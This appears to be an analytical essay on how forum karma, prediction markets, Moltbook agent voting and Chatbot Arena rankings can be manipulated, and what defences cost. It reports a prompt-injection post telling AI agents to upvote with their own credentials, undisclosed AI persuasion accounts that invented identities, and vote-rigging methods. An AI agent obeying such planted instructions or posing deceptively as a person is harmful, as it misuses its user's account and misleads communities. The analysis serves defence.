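Bridging could help when readers downvote some comments because they disagree with them. In the earlier example of 80 forum members who expect AGI soon and 20 who don't, a typical majority comment scored 22, with 24 upvotes from its own side and 2 downvotes from the other. If a sceptic writes an unusually good reply that gets 6 upvotes from other sceptics, and 12 upvotes and 10 downvotes from the majority, it scores only 8.

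If the model places the two camps equally far from zero, a comment's *h*ₙ depends roughly on the midpoint between the camps' average ratings. The majority's comment has 100% approval in one camp and 0% in the other, so its midpoint is 50%. The sceptic's reply has 55% and 100%, so its midpoint is about 77%. Bridging would rank the reply well above the majority's comment.

A correct claim that only one school accepts would have the same 50% midpoint as a false claim with the same support. A post showing that a popular research method doesn't work might please everyone who already doubted the method and nobody who uses it. Bridging would rank this post below a pleasant introduction to the field that 80% of each group liked. Alignment researchers disagree about basic questions, so some of the most important posts may not win over both sides at first.

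Specialist papers have a similar problem. If only interpretability researchers vote on an interpretability paper, and they also tend to vote alike on other posts, the model will treat their support like that of C and D for note 1. The model can't distinguish agreement caused by a shared bias from agreement among the only people who understand the subject. Readers also tend to vote within their own field, which resembles the own-side rating that increased both kinds of error in the simulation.

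A forum may have several divisions at once, for example over how soon AGI will arrive, whether to pause AI development, and whether theory or experiments deserve more effort. X's model allows for only one. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. They found that among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split people along the main political division, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement along the second, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

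Adding a second scale wouldn't by itself get those notes published, because their *h*ₙ would stay low. It would show that they have strong support from one group rather than lukewarm support from everyone. A forum would then have to decide whether a post needs approval across every division or just one. Requiring approval across all of them quickly becomes impractical. Three two-way divisions create eight groups, so a post with 40 voters would have only five in each, even if they were spread evenly. With groups that small, one person changing their mind would move a group's approval by 20 percentage points.

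X keeps a single scale partly because extra ones might pick up differences in taste, such as a liking for humour or a certain writing style. This risk would be greater on a forum, which has far fewer votes. Andreou and Sirivianos also found that notes in Greek reached the public less often mainly because they received fewer ratings, a median of 19 compared with 37 overall. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes estimating each rater's quality as well as their viewpoint so the system needs fewer ratings, which would be useful on a small site.

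A small forum is also easier to attack. If the simulation's 20% threshold applied to a forum with 100 voters, twenty of them could bury one side's work. But X's defence of asking a random sample would be practical on a forum that size. If ten random members were asked to rate each post, a group of five friends would average half a vote per post.

Before adopting bridging, LessWrong could check whether its members have stable divisions to bridge. It could fit the model to most of its past votes with zero, one and two viewpoint scales, and compare how well each version predicts the remaining votes. Andreou and Sirivianos used this test on X's ratings. Adding one scale cut the prediction error from 0.377 to 0.309, and a second cut it to 0.290, but a third made almost no difference. If the first scale barely helped on LessWrong, bridging would give nearly the same ranking as ordinary approval.

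Agreement votes might be better than karma votes for estimating members' viewpoints, because they show what people believe. A viewpoint estimated from a member's agreement votes on comments could also be used to interpret their karma votes on posts.

Even if the test went well, a separate list of posts that both sides value would be safer than a new front-page ranking. X can leave most notes without a verdict, but a front page has to rank every post, and a low bridging score could mean that a post is bad, that it is specialised, or that one side isn't ready to accept it yet.

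## Manipulation of prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Forum users lose nothing by voting carelessly or dishonestly. If they judge badly, people who bet on future events in a prediction market lose money, and people who state probabilities on a forecasting platform such as Metaculus damage their record. LessWrong already uses prediction markets to estimate which of its posts people will still value a year or more later.

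### Weighting opinions by money or by record

A typical market sells "yes" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and "no" shares, which do the opposite. When a yes share costs 40 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 40% likely expects to profit by buying one. Anyone who thinks it is less likely should buy a no share. Under standard assumptions (traders take the price as given and maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth), the price settles at

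*p* = Σ *w*ᵢπᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is trader *i*'s wealth and πᵢ is the probability that trader gives the event. Three traders with $100 each who believe 30%, 40% and 50% produce a price of 40%. If someone with $300 then trades as if the chance were 80%, the price rises to 60%.

Metaculus gives more weight to people who have forecast well in the past, according to an older EA Forum post, *Manifold Markets isn't very good*. In a simple version, the three forecasters above might each have a weight of 1 and the newcomer a weight of 0.2. The newcomer then moves the combined forecast only from 40% to 42.5%, but could move it to 56% with ten such accounts. In the market, splitting $300 among ten accounts doesn't change the effect on the price. Market prices are therefore sybilproof in a way that karma isn't, as long as traders have to fund each account themselves, but rich traders have far more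 influence than poor ones.

Manipulation should also attract people who correct it. If a manipulator pushes the price of "yes" shares in an event with a 40% chance up to 60 cents, "no" shares cost 40 cents and are worth 60 on average. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make prices more accurate, because the chance to win the manipulator's money gives others a reason to become better informed. Dai, Jia and Yu report in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) that researchers have largely accepted a weaker claim, that manipulation need not make prices less accurate.

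Metaculus forecasters have a similar but weaker incentive to correct distortions. *Play Money And Reputation Systems* explains that their scores combine accuracy with accuracy relative to other people. They therefore gain by disagreeing with a distorted forecast. The incentive is weaker because they can't give one forecast extra weight, as a trader can by betting more when sure the price is wrong.

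### What it costs to move a price

Manifold, a site where anyone can create a market, uses a play currency called mana. In early 2024, 100 mana cost $1, and users could turn their winnings into charitable donations at the same rate. Traders buy from the site's software, which holds a reserve of *y* yes shares and *n* no shares. In a market that starts at 50%, the price of a yes share is *n* / (*n* + *y*), and the software follows a constant-product rule. When someone spends *x* mana on yes shares, it adds *x* shares of each kind to the reserve and then hands over *q* yes shares, choosing *q* so that

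(*y* + *x* − *q*)(*n* + *x*) = *yn*.

Suppose the reserve holds 1,000 shares of each kind. A trader who spends 105.5 mana, about a dollar, receives 201 yes shares. The reserve now has 904.5 yes shares and 1,105.5 no shares, so the price has risen from 50% to 55%.

If the true chance is still 50%, those 201 shares are worth 100.5 mana on average, and the trader can expect to lose 5. Someone who buys NO shares until the price returns to 50% can expect to gain the same 5 mana, or about five cents. Pushing the price to 70% would cost 527.5 mana, with an expected loss of 91. The reward for correcting a distortion four times as large is therefore about 18 times as large. In a small market, correcting a five-point error may not be worth anyone's time.

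### The experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long the effects of price manipulation last. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by the same amount in another and left the third alone. No bet cost more than 200 mana, or $2. AI was the most common topic, with 103 markets.

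The bets contained no information, so other traders should have reversed their effect completely, but they reversed less than half of it in two months. The gap between the raised and lowered groups began at 10 points and fell to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 8 points, and it includes 46 markets whose questions had already been settled. Without those markets, the gap was 5.9 points.

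Busier markets recovered faster. The table shows the gap after one week.

| Characteristic | Gap in markets with it | Gap in other markets | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous day | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
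| Total trading at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

Only the first difference is significant at the 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign these characteristics at random. But all five differences are in the direction their theory predicts. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the original gap remained after a week.

Their simulations suggest why. With 11 traders who held to their own beliefs, the price eventually recovered only about 40% of the way, because each trader had limited money and disliked risk. With 61 traders, it recovered 82%. If traders instead adopted the market price as their own belief, the price didn't recover at all. A Metaculus forecast may help because it gives traders a second number to compare with the price.

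Automated traders didn't solve the problem either. Bots do much of the trading on Manifold, and many look for mispriced markets. A bot can easily detect that a price has jumped five points, but it can't distinguish a random bet from a well-informed one without information about the question.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test between December 2024 and February 2025 in 110 markets that used Sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for dollars. This time they moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. It seemed to close faster than in the main experiment, but the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, the gap closed by 51% in the play-money markets and 43% in the Sweepcash ones, so there is no clear sign that real money made prices harder to manipulate.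 Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets before the researchers had a full week of data for all of them.

The experiment may have worked partly because the changes were small. If a market on whether an AI company will release a model this year moves from 50% to 55%, traders can easily imagine that someone has new information. A sudden move to 90% would look suspicious, and betting against it would offer a much larger reward. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore expect medium-sized changes to persist best, but they didn't vary the size enough to test this. They also made only one bet per market, while a determined manipulator could make several or post misleading comments to support them.

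### Why earlier studies found that manipulation fades

Colin Camerer ran a similar experiment at racetracks in the 1990s, betting on randomly chosen horses and cancelling the bets about 12 minutes later. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Later research on political markets also found brief effects, and in a 2004 review, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little visible effect after a short transition.

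The racetrack result offers limited reassurance about forecasting markets. Cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds, so Camerer's test mainly measured whether other bettors had followed it. Those bettors also had plenty of experience with similar races and probably agreed roughly on what the odds should be. Traders betting on AI policy two years from now have no such history to draw on, and they may have to wait two years to be paid.

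Most studies of political markets had too few cases to measure a lasting effect of manipulation. In one experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, researchers placed 15 bets in two related markets. If prices later moved back, the researchers couldn't easily tell whether traders had countered the bets or election news had moved the prices. With 817 separate markets, the effects of such news mostly average out.

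This doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, who argue that manipulation attracts informed traders by offering them a profit. On Manifold, that profit was a few cents. The busier markets did recover faster, as Hanson and Oprea would predict.

Large markets have a different weakness, because one trader can bet a great deal of money. Much of the early evidence that prediction markets are accurate came from sites such as PredictIt, which limited each person to a few thousand dollars per market. In 2024, one French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange, and temporarily raised Trump's odds. That trader may have been sincere, but a manipulator could have done the same.

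*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a trader. The distortion grew with the trader's share of the market's money and the size of the trader's error. In the weighted-average formula, for example, someone who has 10% of the money and overestimates an event's chance by 20 points raises the price by 2 points. Prices usually recovered in the simulations, but more slowly when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds.

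### Many wallets and fake volume

Extra accounts don't give a trader's money more influence over a price, but they have other uses, such as collecting free currency. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, a 2025 post about betting on Manifold, implies a bonus of about 25 mana for the first market a user trades in each day. A trader with a hundred accounts could collect about 2,500 mana a day until the site noticed them, then use it to move prices.

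Accounts can also hide who is trading. Six newly created Polymarket wallets made roughly $1.2 million by betting on a military strike between Iran and Israel in October 2024, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). In April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first federal charges for insider trading on a prediction market, accusing a soldier of using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000. Insider trading usually makes a price more accurate, but it takes money from honest traders, who may then leave.

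The most common abuse of multiple accounts may be wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to create the appearance of activity. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for groups of Polymarket wallets that kept opening and closing positions and traded mostly with one another. They first gave each wallet a score *x*⁰ based on how often it closed its positions, then repeatedly updated it with

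*x* = ½(*x*⁰ + average score of its trading partners),

counting each partner in proportion to the shares traded. A wallet that starts at 0.9 and trades only with others scoring 0.9 stays at 0.9. An honest trading bot might also start at 0.9, but if its partners average 0.1, its score falls to 0.5.

Their method flagged 14% of Polymarket's 1.26 million wallets and nearly 25% of its trading volume up to October 2025. The flagged share of volume peaked near 60% in December 2024. Some clusters contained tens of thousands of wallets. Polymarket didn't check users' identities or charge trading fees, and many users expected it to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency. Its home page ranked markets by trading volume over the past day, so fake trades could attract readers to a market, much as early fake upvotes attract readers to a forum post.

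Other estimates are lower, partly because researchers measured different things:

- *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the same method to a smaller set of markets and flagged 13.8% of traded shares.
- *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 17.7% of wallets did a suspiciously large part of their trading with a few partners, but these wallets accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent.
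- *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only wallets trading with themselves or straight back and forth. The median share across 600 markets was 0.97%, which the study treats as a minimum.

Nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check these methods against, but it seems safe to say that there were many, and that trading volume is a poor measure of how many people back a price.

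LessWrong could look for voting rings by applying the same kind of score to upvotes instead of trades, though it would also flag friends who honestly like each other's work. Markets have one advantage over voting here, because colluding traders risk losing money and colluding voters don't. Sirolly and colleagues found that clusters of wash traders usually lost money overall, because outsiders sometimes took the other side of their trades.

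### When traders can influence the outcome

A prediction market can have accurate prices and still reward manipulation if traders can affect the event they are betting on. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Dai and colleagues found that net order flow on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, then rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of these periods. The resulting price changes partly reversed soon afterwards, which suggests that some traders were pushing Bitcoin's price past its starting level to win their bets.

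The researchers examined the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading. In those periods, a side with a market probability of 90 to 100% lost 34% of the time when the late trades went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods. They identified 821 wallets likely used for manipulation, which together made $8.2 million in two months.

In August 2026, Polymarket began using an average price instead of the price at a single moment, and soon chose the last 60 seconds as the averaging period. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets that met the researchers' definition had made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods. In the next 79 days, the same wallets made about $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen wallets that made money. The last-second trading also nearly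 disappeared, which is better evidence that averaging worked.

Outcomes can also be open to interpretation. On Polymarket, someone proposes a result and puts down a deposit, and others have between two hours and two days to object. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If a dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer, and those who hold more get more votes. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

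That penalty encourages people to predict the majority, which may not mean telling the truth. A few holders can also decide the result. *SoK* (2025), a review of these markets, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled over 65%, enough to pass a decision. If those holders bet on a large market, they could gain more from a false ruling than they would lose if the token fell in value.

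Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted 558 disputes in markets with a combined trading volume of $972 million. One market, with over $200 million in trading, was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders considered this a suit, but others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. UMA's token holders ruled that he hadn't worn one, and many traders accused them of manipulation, which its co-founder denied.

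Most rulings seem less contentious. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules for 259 disputed markets and let them search for information published before the vote. The best model's answer matched the final ruling in 232 cases, which suggests that token holders usually reach the answer that the public evidence supports. Any dishonest rulings would be among the other 27, along with the model's own mistakes.

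### Markets on the LessWrong Review

LessWrong users can influence the outcome of any bet about LessWrong votes. Barnett (2020) asked on Metaculus, *How much karma will the top LessWrong post in 2020 have?* The 46 forecasters collectively predicted 265 points, and the result was 310. Six users with strong votes worth 8 points each could have accounted for the 45-point difference.

LessWrong now runs markets on Manifold. When a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on whether it will finish in the top 50 or so of that year's Review. The market starts at 14%, which is close to the average success rate, since one user counted 364 posts from 2024 that had reached 100 karma. If the price goes above 50%, the site shows the post's karma in gold. The team explained in *New LessWrong review winner UI* that accurate forecasts of the Review might give authors better incentives than karma does.

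Many of these markets have attracted no traders, so their 14% is not evidence about the particular post. The 2025 post about betting on them lists some obviously mispriced posts, including fundraising appeals, April Fools' jokes and the announcement of a famous psychologist's death. Readers upvoted these for good reasons but were unlikely to choose them as the year's most valuable writing. The 2025 post's author estimated that correcting a price earned about ten cents' worth of mana, and traded mainly for practice and because the wrong prices were irritating.

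A little money can also move these prices a long way. The market page for an alignment post, *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, showed a price of 24% after one trader had bet 10 mana. For a market that starts at probability *a* instead of 50%, Manifold keeps

*y*^*a* × *n*^(1−*a*)

constant. If the 10 mana raised the price from 14% to 24%, the market began with about 100 shares of each kind, and another 20 mana would have taken it to 50%. That is less than the daily bonus. If 24% was the right price, anyone who corrected the distortion could expect to earn about 6 mana, and would have to wait for the Review to collect it.

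Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists 40 of LessWrong's markets, apparently those with the most money involved. Twenty-six had fewer than ten traders. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that small from their main experiment, so the slow recovery they measured may be too optimistic for these markets. The few traders who take part do seem to make sensible distinctions, putting an event announcement at 2% and a well-known paper on controlling untrusted AI systems at 95%.

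The markets' past results could show whether they improve on the starting price. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and leaving every market at 14% gives about 0.12. LessWrong could calculate the score from prices a month after each post appeared, separately for markets with many and few traders. A forecast based on karma alone would be harder to beat than the starting price, since a post with 300 points probably has a better chance than one with 100.

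More money would attract more traders and make the prices harder to manipulate, but it would also give people a reason to manipulate the Review itself. Only 363 people voted in the Review of 2024's posts, according to *Voting results for the 2024 Review*, and the site weighted each person's votes by the strength of their strong vote. If a market paid thousands of dollars, a few well-established users could profit by betting on a borderline post and then voting for it.

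The gold karma could also help a forecast come true, because a post that stands out may attract more readers and nominations. Averaging the price, as Polymarket does, wouldn't prevent someone from exploiting this, because distortions on Manifold can last for weeks. A simpler safeguard would be to show the number of traders beside each forecast and keep the karma its ordinary colour until at least ten people have traded.

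## AI agents as voters and as holders of reputation

LessWrong gives heavier votes to people with more karma, on the assumption that karma takes effort to earn. Suppose someone needs 15 minutes to write a useful comment, and each comment earns 3 points. Bringing one account to 100 karma, where its strong vote is worth 3 points, takes 34 comments, or eight and a half hours. Ten such accounts take 85 hours and can add 30 points to a post, slightly more than the average post's 27.8. Few people care enough about one post to spend that long promoting it. If a language model writes the comments, the person only has to set up the accounts and wait.

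The accounts' comments might even be good enough to help readers, but the accounts do harm when they vote, because one person's opinion then counts ten times.

In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers took a few weeks to build up about 100 karma on each of five Reddit accounts, mostly by chatting helpfully about games. They labelled the accounts as bots and wanted only enough karma for people to take them seriously. On LessWrong, strong votes from five accounts with that much karma would add up to 15 points.

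### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that language models had written them.

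The team described its method in a summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The account typically posted the winner about 15 minutes later. For some posts, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content, so the process wasn't fully automatic.

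The accounts earned over 10,000 karma. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, report 34 accounts with 6 to 12 deltas each. They averaged about 300 karma per account. With that much karma on LessWrong, each account could have cast a strong vote worth 4 points, and all 34 together could have added 136 points to a post. Karma is probably easier to earn on Reddit, which has far more voters than LessWrong, but the accounts weren't trying to earn it.

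Posters awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the replies written without personal information, and 9% of the replies from a model trained on the community's own successful comments, compared with 3% for human replies. These rates exclude more than half of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because those posts were no longer on the site, and the rates for them may have been different.

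According to the team, users never suggested that AI had written the comments, but some may have suspected it and kept quiet. In their later announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators had to reassure people that they could discuss the fake accounts without breaking a community rule.

Reddit's software detected more of the accounts. Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a reposted news article, reports that spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else. That leaves 13, which matches the number the moderators listed as still active. A Reddit spokesperson also said that the company had identified most of the accounts before the team came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But at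 4 points each, the 13 remaining accounts could still have added 52 points to a LessWrong post, and a small forum lacks a security staff like Reddit's.

The accounts also invented life stories. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience. On an alignment forum, the equivalent might be a commenter who claims to have tried a method at work and found that it failed. Readers can't check a pseudonymous user's experience the way they can check an argument.

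One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics they had ever seen. Others worried that people would stop believing they were arguing with humans, which would damage the community even if no individual comment did much harm.

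The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The moderators reported that the team had switched from the value-based arguments in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. The team later apologised and decided not to publish.

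A forum that wants to know how many AI agents its moderators miss would have to run a similar test, but it could ask its users for permission first. One reader of Retraction Watch's article suggested asking a community in general terms whether it would accept deceptive research. LessWrong could let users opt in to occasional tests, show the AI-written comments only to those users, and reveal a month later which comments were AI-written.

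### What agents do with votes on Moltbook

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, has posts, comments, votes and karma like Reddit's, but its users are AI agents. Officially, people can only watch. Meta bought the site in March, and by May it had over 200,000 agents that a human had verified, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026).

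The agents on Moltbook hardly voted. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. The median post had no upvotes, 99.1% of posts had no downvotes, and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. Downvotes made up 0.6% of votes on Moltbook posts, compared with 10 to 20% of votes on Reddit.

The missing votes seem to result from the agents' instructions. Every 30 minutes, each agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. The checklist included commenting but not upvoting, and general advice elsewhere to upvote good posts made little difference. The missing votes are therefore weak evidence of how well agents could judge research, but they suggest that an agent's votes depend heavily on its instructions. An operator could easily add a line about upvoting every post on a favoured research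 agenda.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the votes carry no information about quality, partly because a post's length barely predicted its upvotes. This is weak evidence, since length is a poor measure of quality. Whether voters mark down spam is a better test. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that posts promoting cryptocurrencies got lower scores than others, but not low enough to stop groups of coordinated accounts. Moltbook itself had to step in, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that the platform had deleted 57,093 posts, including 89% of everything posted on 9 February.

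Researchers disagree about what karma measures on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no correlation between an account's karma and its follower count (*r* = 0.001). Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found a moderate correlation (*r* = 0.43) in a much smaller sample of 3,050 posts. They took this as evidence that agents follow accounts they have reason to trust.

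A few unusual accounts may explain the difference. The five with the most karma hold 551,000 points, about a sixth of the total, but average only ten posts each. Outliers like these can hide a correlation among ordinary accounts, and a small sample may not include any outliers. The top account has 235,000 karma and four posts. Even if each post had matched the most upvoted one in the data, which has 7,858 upvotes, the four would have earned the account only about 31,000 karma. The rest may have come from comments, deleted posts or a flaw in the voting software.

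Even the higher correlation isn't good evidence of trust. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) found that early accounts had collected far more upvotes. Those accounts also had more time to attract followers, so karma and followers could rise together without agents judging anyone's reliability.

Moltbook had several security problems that could have affected votes. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20000 emails* reports that a researcher, Gal Nagli, could create more than 400,000 accounts because the site set no limit. An exposed database also let anyone take control of any agent, according to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. The AI Times' *Moltbook security vulnerabilities exposed* mentions the flaw that affected votes most directly, a race condition that let bots inflate karma. In a typical race condition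 of this kind, an account sends several votes at once, and they all pass the check for an earlier vote because none has been recorded yet. The report is brief and gives little evidence that anyone used the flaw on a large scale.

Some attackers addressed the agents directly. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a post titled "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", which included a command for other agents to run with their own credentials. Reading the post could be enough to recruit an agent as a voter, so the attacker would not need to organize a voting group beforehand. LessWrong would face the same risk if members let their agents browse the site while logged in. A post could then contain instructions to upvote it, and the votes would come from real members' accounts with years of legitimately earned karma.

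It's also unclear how many people were behind the agents. AISTR's *What Is Moltbook?* cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Among agents linked to an X account, Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one per account and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person with 88 X accounts would have looked like 88 people in their analysis, and 71% of the X accounts had a default picture and no biography.

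### How many votes it takes to rig Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer. A high rank brings a company publicity and customers, so companies have a financial incentive to cheat.

The site gives each model a score *ξ* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

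*P*(A beats B) = e^*ξ*ᴬ / (e^*ξ*ᴬ + e^*ξ*ᴮ).

It then chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. A model that scores one point higher than another should beat it about 73% of the time.

The obvious attack is to recognise a favoured model's answers and always vote for them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that 126 such votes would move the model in 129th place up by one, and 1,246 would move it up by 50. With over 190 models on the site, any given model appears in about 1% of pairs, so an attacker would have to go through more than 10,000 pairs to cast those 126 votes.

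Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the other 99%. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote can help a model that isn't in the pair. If the favoured model is just behind B, for example, voting for C over B lowers B's score and may let the favoured model overtake it. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred votes cast this way could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, rigging raised a model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

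Reaching the top takes more work. *InterPol* (2026) estimated that moving a model from fifth place to first would take 45,800 pairs if the attacker voted only when that model appeared, and 22,200 if they also voted against higher-ranked rivals.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler rule on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. The attacker votes for the favoured model if it appears, and otherwise for the worse of the two models shown. Many models rose two or three places with fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. The attacker can also ask questions in a language the favoured model handles unusually well, or enter copies of a model that the favoured model beats more easily than its rivals do. Combining all these methods raised one model by 45 places.

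These attacks were simulated, so they don't show that any company has rigged the real ranking, but they do show that the site's defences would do little to slow one down. Chatbot Arena discards votes if an answer reveals the model's name, but attackers can recognise a model by its style. Fleisig and colleagues identified models whose weights are public with over 80% precision. Attackers who sometimes misidentify a model need only slightly more votes. When recognition was right only 90% of the time, climbing 50 places took 1,383 votes instead of 1,246.

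The site also looks for unusual voting patterns and could limit how many votes each IP address casts in a day. At 20 votes a day, an attack that needs 10,000 pairs would take one address 500 days. An attack that needs 400 pairs would take 20 days, or four days with five addresses. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that the site still needed stronger ones.

Attackers would have an easier time on LessWrong than on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's random pairing makes a simple attack take about a hundred times as much work, whereas a forum voter can go straight to the post they want to promote. Voting against rivals also works on LessWrong, because posts compete for a limited number of places on the front page. Downvoting the three posts just above a favoured post can help it as much as upvoting it.

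### AI-written posts and automated accounts on the forums

LessWrong's moderators reject new authors' posts that break the site's policy on AI-written text, while the EA Forum relies more on automatic posting limits and on staff who pick out good posts. Neither forum seems to have published a count of its automated accounts or an estimate of how much AI-written text gets past its moderators.

These measures apply to writing, so they do little about voting. An agent that only votes submits no text for a moderator to reject.

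A ban on AI-written text also becomes harder to enforce as the text improves, and it can catch honest people who use a model to polish their English. For votes, whether one person controls several accounts matters more than whether a human or an AI wrote a comment. A forum could let openly labelled agents comment but not vote. Honest operators would lose little under this rule, but it wouldn't stop dishonest operators, who would leave off the label.

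Even honest agents would be a problem if their votes counted like everyone else's, because many of them run on the same few models and are likely to make the same mistakes. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average vote is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 3.3. The agents could add 100 points to a post while supplying little more information than three people. If a forum wants AI opinions on research, it would do better to show them as a separate rating.

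### What each defence costs honest users

When good comments are no longer evidence of a person's effort, a forum can require something else that is hard to fake. Each option burdens honest users differently.

| Defence | Cost to honest users | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Giving staff a real name and waiting for approval | Pay other people to pass the check |
| Invitation | Finding a member willing to vouch for them | Earn invitations with AI-written work |
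| Fee | Money, which matters most to students and people in poorer countries | Pay, if the influence is worth more than the fee |
| Proof of personhood | Enrolling with an outside service, perhaps with a face or iris scan | Rent or buy accounts from real people |

Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a distinct human without necessarily revealing which one. An outside service checks each person once and gives them a digital credential, which produces a code that stays the same on one site but differs between sites. If someone tries to open a second LessWrong account, the credential produces the same code as before, so the forum can refuse. The code doesn't reveal the person's name, and LessWrong can't match it with their code on the EA Forum.

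This protects pseudonymous critics better than an ordinary identity check, as long as they trust the outside service. Many people won't want to scan their faces to vote on a blog post, though large platforms may make such checks more familiar. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites a March 2026 news headline that Reddit might soon ask to see users' faces to keep AI bots out.

Proof of personhood also doesn't show whether the verified person is the one voting. Someone can verify an account and hand it to an agent, or sell its votes. Steemit, a site where votes determined how much authors earned, had a large market for them. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found 2.9 million payments, 16% of all transfers on the site, after which the recipient voted for a post the payer had linked to. The busiest seller made nearly $1 million from about 113,000 such trades,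 or roughly $9 each. Votes on alignment forums don't earn authors money, so a similar market is unlikely unless funders or employers start to rely heavily on karma.

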